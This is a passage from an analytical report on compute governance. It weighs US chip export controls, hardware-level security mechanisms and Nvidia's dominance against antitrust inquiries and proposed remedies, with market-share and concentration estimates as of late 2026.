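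Whether the controls have sped up Chinese chipmaking is more contested. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the controls may be helping Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers in a way that subsidies never could. The $70 billion is an investment writer's figure, but the mechanism is plausible. A Chinese developer who can't count on Nvidia has to buy domestic chips and write software for them, and the designers can spend the revenue on better chips. Sastry and colleagues warned about this decoupling in 2024.

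But Beijing was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022, so some of this growth would have happened anyway. In *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, Egan calls it an illusion that sales can trap China inside the American technology ecosystem. The controls also deny Chinese manufacturers equipment such as EUV machines, without which they struggle to make advanced chips in quantity, even when demand is high. SMIC, China's largest foundry, is still a small fraction of TSMC's size.

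The chip controls increase demand for Chinese chips, while the equipment controls limit how many China can make. If the equipment controls hold, a large protected market may help Huawei only a little for several years, but if they fail, the chip controls will have helped fund a competing supply chain. The policy therefore depends more on ASML's monopoly than on Nvidia's dominance. Frequent policy reversals also weaken the case for selling to China, because Chinese buyers who have seen supply stop and start have good reason to build up domestic suppliers even while they can buy American chips.

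### A condition that may expire

A Chinese supply chain would also limit on-chip governance, because American officials could not require security modules in chips that Chinese companies design and manufacture. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) treats concentrated manufacturing as temporary. He bases the case for governing compute on the other three properties from the 2024 argument, and warns that time is running out for hardware-level governance that depends on concentration.

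Ansari, a computer engineer, reviews 20 mechanisms and rates how close each is to working. Cloud billing records are ready to use. Software that recognizes AI training works when the customer cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. The mechanisms that an international treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters that count operations, are the least mature.

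Security hardware would take up little of a chip. One design would scatter 10,000 security blocks across it, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, for a total of less than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100. Protecting a meter from the chip's owner is harder than fitting the hardware on the chip. Nvidia's chips already contain counters that track operations, but engineers built them to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari thinks it would be enough for tampering to leave evidence, as it is for nuclear inspections.

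Time may be the tighter constraint. Aarne and colleagues estimated that developing on-chip governance mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and Ansari adds four years for wide deployment. A full program that began in December 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari considers this about as long as the window before China or anyone else can make competitive chips in quantity, though the comparison is rough because nobody knows when that will happen. Still, it gives supporters a reason to start development before they settle what the mechanisms should enforce.

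The concentration in question is in manufacturing, so antitrust action against Nvidia alone would leave Ansari's window about as wide as before.

### The supplier as opponent

A regulator that relies on one dominant supplier has to deal with that supplier's interests. Nvidia has long argued that controls make America lose customers and influence. In his written testimony for the December 3 hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang argues that the country gains when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He adds that America should get the most advanced chips first and in greater numbers than any other country. He accepts that export compliance is essential but maintains that "no company alone can stop smuggling" because the problem is too complex.

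The researchers accept part of this argument. CNAS also worried in 2024 that broad controls would harm American firms and drive American technology out of supply chains, so it wanted narrower controls with better enforcement. The researchers and Huang disagree about what sales to China achieve. Huang expects them to keep foreign developers on American technology. Egan expects China to build its own chips whatever Nvidia sells, in which case the sales give Chinese developers more compute now and bring little lasting influence. Huang's argument is stronger for countries without their own chip industry to promote.

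Nvidia's position on chip security has been less consistent. The company privately told Representative Bill Foster that the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act were technically feasible while the industry opposed the bill, according to Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* report. It has since deployed its own technology for detecting smuggling, Fleet Intelligence. On November 30 it announced that small cloud companies would have to verify the identity and location of the people using its advanced chips, as Stepansky (2026) reports in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*. It also promised to support congressional efforts to limit chip transfers.

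One dominant company can thus impose a rule on hundreds of customers almost overnight, which is the advantage compute-governance researchers see in concentration. But Nvidia announced the measures the day before Huang was to begin a series of hearings in Congress, and without a legal requirement it could relax them once the pressure passes. It also earns money from the buyers it is supposed to screen. Senators asked about its sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that lawmakers suspect of diverting chips to China. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia is still investigating.

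The case involved Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned on November 12. The finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, PBS News reports in *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). Huang had not disclosed a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom the press describes as a suspected Chinese spy. He denies giving her confidential information. Nvidia's board brought him back 11 days later. Mollman and Feldman report that during his absence Trump called him twice and Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. The Trump administration also decides which chips Nvidia may sell.

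Congress is now examining the government's role as well. Senator Elizabeth Warren said a main question was "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. BIS is part of Lutnick's department, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

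More competition among chip designers would not necessarily weaken opposition to controls. Smaller companies can lobby through a trade association, and all of them would like to sell to China. But each would have less money to spend on lobbying and a smaller share of the chip supply to withhold, and some might support a security requirement they could meet before their rivals. Officials could also compare several companies' accounts of what is technically possible. Because Nvidia is so far ahead, the government now depends heavily on Nvidia's engineers to explain what the chips can do and on its sales staff to notice where they go.

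## The antitrust case against Nvidia and how far it conflicts with oversight, 2023 to 2026

Antitrust advocates object to the same dependence on Nvidia, but mainly because of how it affects customers and rivals. Vipra and Myers West made this case in *Computational Power and AI*, a 2023 report for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies. They argue that access to scarce compute determines who can build AI, what kind they build and who profits from it.

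### What the critics object to

One complaint is about Nvidia's software, CUDA. Most AI developers know it, and other chips take more programming or more specialized knowledge. A company that switches to AMD has to adapt and retest its programs, so AMD's chips must be much cheaper or better to justify the switch.

Another antitrust concern is that Nvidia sells its chips together with other products. In comments on Bloomberg's *How the AI Boom Created the Most Valuable Monopolies in History*, Daniel Hanley of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, calls the result a "walled garden" that steers buyers to Nvidia's own hardware. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that American officials have asked whether Nvidia gives better prices and supply to customers who buy complete systems or use only its technology, and whether it penalizes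 customers who buy from others.

Critics also say Nvidia favors some customers. In 2023 the H100, then its best chip, had a long waiting list. Nvidia had given early access to CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner that now rents out chips. Observers thought Nvidia was holding back supplies from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which design their own chips. Nvidia acknowledges it favors customers it expects to start using the chips quickly.

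Nvidia also invests in its buyers. It put $100 million into CoreWeave, which then borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia may face an antitrust suit over how it helps small cloud companies finance chip purchases.

The complaint about favored customers is the closest to compute governance. A long waiting list suggests that Nvidia charges less than some buyers would pay, so it has to choose among them by something other than price. Sastry and colleagues say governments could allocate compute for public ends. During a shortage, Nvidia already does much of the allocating for its own commercial reasons.

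### The remedies, and how they could misfire

Vipra and Myers West propose seven measures. Three would separate businesses: cloud services from chip design, chips from their software, and AI development from cloud services. They would accept a duty to make the software work with rivals' hardware instead of separating it from the chips. The other four measures are equal treatment of customers, early action against mergers, enforcement against bundling and restrictive licenses, and rules for the marketplaces where cloud providers sell access to AI models.

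Some of these could help Nvidia. Google and Amazon, both large cloud providers, are among its main rivals in chip design. If an authority made them give up chip design, the spun-off chip businesses would lose their guaranteed customers. They might win others, since an independent maker of Google's chips could sell to every cloud provider, but Nvidia would probably gain in the meantime.

Banning Nvidia from backing small cloud companies could backfire in a similar way. Vipra and Myers West recognize that Nvidia supports these companies partly to create competition for the largest cloud providers, which might otherwise take over more of the chip market. Without that support, Amazon, Microsoft and Google would face fewer competitors.

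Another, more general argument for leaving Nvidia alone is that a rival with a better chip could end its dominance. Bloomberg notes that earlier technology monopolies ended largely because of rivals, and less because of regulators. But this is less reassuring if the leading company can buy its challengers, or license their technology and hire their founders, before they become a threat. The Justice Department is now examining a deal of this kind.

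### The inquiries as of December 2026

The Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since the Biden administration. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the inquiry covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers. The inquiry was still open in mid-November, when *美国司法部对英伟达启动多项调查* (杨, 2026) summarized a report by the news site Semafor. Semafor found no sign that the department planned criminal charges against Nvidia or Huang.

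In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running trained AI models. It also hired several Groq executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross, but did not buy the company. Stan puts the deal at $20 billion, while Kitson (2026) puts it at $17 billion in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review.

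Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that a merger case against Nvidia over the deal would be hard to prove. Merger law generally applies when control of a company changes hands, but Groq still exists and can license the same technology to others. The department would have to argue that the deal worked as a merger because Groq can no longer compete as it did. It could seek fines but is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal. Nvidia presents the deal as American innovation working as intended, but this does not address how the deal was structured.

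In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models and data, for $12.9 billion. Nvidia promised to keep the platform open and expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027. Justice Department officials are asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals. The department declined to comment on the matter but said it would keep prioritizing advancing "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI.

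The Justice Department's chip-smuggling investigation is separate from its antitrust investigation. The department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, not a subject, according to ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026). It therefore wants Nvidia's help in enforcing export controls while it investigates the company's conduct towards customers and rivals.

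France has the most advanced European case. Investigators raided Nvidia's French offices in September 2023, and in July 2026 the competition authority's chief investigator told reporters that the inquiry was near its end, without giving a date for a ruling. Stanciuc (2026), in *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*, describes the authority's 2024 market study as a warning about dependence on CUDA, but Kirkwood writes that the study found Nvidia was probably abusing its dominance. Only a ruling against Nvidia can establish an abuse, although a market study can identify the risk of one.

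Elsewhere in Europe, authorities have moved more slowly. The European Commission began informally gathering views on the GPU market in 2023. By December 2025, Britain's competition authority had mapped more than 90 partnerships and investments among Nvidia and five other technology companies but had taken no formal action. Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the French authority co-hosted a meeting of G7 competition agencies on December 4, 2026, about the inputs AI needs.

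China investigated whether Nvidia had kept the promises it made when it bought Mellanox, a networking company. Some observers saw the investigation as retaliation for American export controls, and Kirkwood reports that China dropped it after trade agreements with the United States. If those observers are right, China was using antitrust law much as the United States uses export controls, to put pressure on the other country through a company they both depend on.

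Kirkwood fears that governments will go easy on Nvidia because their own AI plans rely on its chips. The inquiries have moved slowly, which is consistent with that fear, but cases about a dominant firm's conduct usually take years anyway.

### How much AI compute comes from Nvidia

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, estimates how many chips the largest designers have delivered. It converts them to a common unit by comparing each chip's speed on eight-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100. By this measure, Nvidia had supplied 65% of cumulative AI compute by the end of 2025, Google 18%, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei the other 17%.

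In the same data, Nvidia's share falls from 100% in early 2022 to 65%, but this exaggerates the growth of competition because Epoch initially counted only Nvidia. Its figures begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others.

The estimates are also rough. Epoch's 90% ranges mostly extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, though it is more confident in its Nvidia figures. If it underestimated all four rivals by that factor, Nvidia's share would be 55%, and if it overestimated them all, 74%. Epoch is unlikely to have erred in the same direction on all four, so the true share is probably closer to 65%.

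A duty to report chip deliveries would cover 65% of the compute if it applied only to Nvidia, and 83% if it also applied to Google. Covering the rest would require reports from three more companies, including Huawei, which is unlikely to report to an American agency.

The figures can also be compared with the rest of the supply chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Nvidia's 65% contributes 4,225 points and Google's 18% another 324. The other three companies add about 96 points if they split their combined 17% equally, and almost 289 if one of them has nearly all of it.

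| Step | Shares used | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC 90% | At least 8,100 |
| AI chip design | Nvidia 65%, Google 18%, three others 17% | About 4,650 to 4,840 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | About 3,900 |

Chip design is thus highly concentrated, but much less so than lithography or packaging. However, Epoch's figure is a share of computing power delivered over several years, and some of those chips may not be running yet. It also includes chips that Google makes for its own data centres. A competition authority would look at current sales instead, and the result would depend on how it defined the market. Bloomberg puts Nvidia's share of AI accelerators at about 92%. That share alone would put the index above 8,400, higher than the minimum for packaging.

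The two figures suit different purposes. A regulator looking for very large training runs needs to count all the compute, including Google's, while a start-up that wants to own its chips is concerned with who will sell to it.

### Do the two camps disagree?

The opposition between compute-governance researchers and antitrust advocates is largely an inference from their arguments. Sastry and colleagues find concentrated supply useful, while Vipra and Myers West want less concentration. But Sastry and colleagues' 2024 paper does not oppose antitrust action against Nvidia, and Belfield and Heim have each supported some antitrust scrutiny of the compute industry.

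The antitrust side also draws on the researchers' work. Vipra and Myers West cite Heim on the cost of compute, and Belfield and Hua on companies' fears that their suppliers will start competing with them. Vipra and Myers West argue that separating AI developers from cloud providers would make it clearer who is responsible for a model's safety, which fits with Heim and colleagues' call for independent clouds. They also accuse some supporters of export controls of trying to reduce existential risk, such as human extinction, while "ignoring near-term harms".

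### What each remedy would do to oversight

Blocking the Hugging Face purchase would make a chip regulator's job almost no harder, because the platform distributes models and data, and Nvidia's chips would still come from the same factories and go to the same buyers. Blocking the Groq deal would add a little work, because a stronger independent Groq would be one more chip designer for export officials to vet. Any successful start-up would add about the same amount.

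A ban on bundling would also leave the production records intact, but it might make chips a little harder to track after they leave the factory. If customers bought fewer complete systems from Nvidia and more separate chips, the chips would pass through more server makers and resellers, the part of the supply chain where smuggling already happens. A reporting rule for resellers would address this more directly than letting Nvidia bundle its products.

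An equal-treatment rule needs more care, because a strict duty to serve every customer on the same terms could stop Nvidia from turning away a suspicious buyer. Nvidia has just told small cloud companies to verify who uses its advanced chips, and it can enforce that by refusing to supply any that don't. The rule would have to let Nvidia refuse a sale on security grounds, and someone would have to check that it did not use security as an excuse to punish customers who also buy from AMD.

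Opening CUDA to other chips could weaken export controls on China, though it would not make chips harder to track. Vipra and Myers West want developers to be able to switch suppliers easily. If programs written for Nvidia ran well on any chip, they might run well on Huawei's too, and Chinese developers would have less reason to smuggle or rent American hardware. An antitrust order could require Nvidia to support only certain rivals, but Huawei could also use the necessary specifications once they were public. Any order should exclude the firmware and security keys that on-chip governance would rely on.

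The effect of a break-up depends on where the authority divides the company. Vipra and Myers West suggest separating Nvidia's chips from its software, which would leave a single chip company with the same 65% of compute, so a regulator could still get delivery figures from one source.

Dividing Nvidia into three equal chip designers would change more. A regulator would need reports from three companies to cover the same 65%, and from four to cover 83%. The index would fall to between about 1,830 and 2,020, still just above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Collecting three reports instead of one would add little difficulty. Getting three companies to build equally good security features would be harder, although they would all start from the same designs. Vipra and Myers West do not propose such a split.

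### What control of TSMC and ASML leaves out

Rival designers outside China would still depend on TSMC and ASML, so a government could still count advanced chips and restrict who has them made. On-chip governance would be harder to preserve, because TSMC manufactures the designs that customers send it and cannot add a security module on its own.

Each designer would have to cooperate, and a smuggler could choose the chip with the weakest protection. If one of six designers had a bad security module, that might leave a large gap unless the law kept its chip out of risky markets. But a flaw in a dominant company's module could affect most of the world's AI chips at once. Vipra and Myers West similarly argue that concentrated compute in general creates single points of failure. A common standard with outside testing would help in both cases.

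Chinese chips are a bigger gap in oversight, because American security requirements don't apply to them. Leaving Nvidia's dominance alone would do little to close that gap. Of the antitrust remedies, only opening CUDA seems likely to affect Huawei much, and it would help the company.

### Whether competition would mean more chips

In the earlier example of a cap on chips, each chip cost $20 to make. A monopolist would sell 40 chips at $60 each, and competing firms would sell a total of 80 at $20 each.

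Now suppose there is only enough packaging and memory for 40 chips. Competing designers would also sell 40, and buyers would still pay $60. The designers would bid against each other for packaging and memory, and the suppliers could take most of the $40 margin on each chip. Competition would reduce Nvidia's profit without giving customers more or cheaper chips. But if there were enough packaging and memory for 60 chips, competition would raise sales from 40 to 60 and lower the price to $40.

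The real market is probably closer to the first case for now. The Taipei trade publication DigiTimes reported in October that Samsung's record quarter came from higher prices, not more chips. Samsung expects no relief for buyers before 2028. Samsung makes many kinds of memory, so this is only indirect evidence about the memory in AI chips. But Nvidia has little reason to hold back production if it can already sell everything its suppliers let it make.

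Competition could still raise output in other ways. Higher prices for packaging and memory would encourage suppliers to build more factories, though very large orders from a dominant buyer can do the same. Some rivals also need fewer of the scarce parts. Cerebras, for example, makes an enormous chip with built-in memory, so its growth would depend less on the supply of separate memory chips.

Antitrust action would affect the pace of AI more once packaging and memory are plentiful again, so it is less worrying in the short term for people who want AI development to slow down. A case that began now might not end much before the shortages do, since the French inquiry took almost three years to get near a decision.
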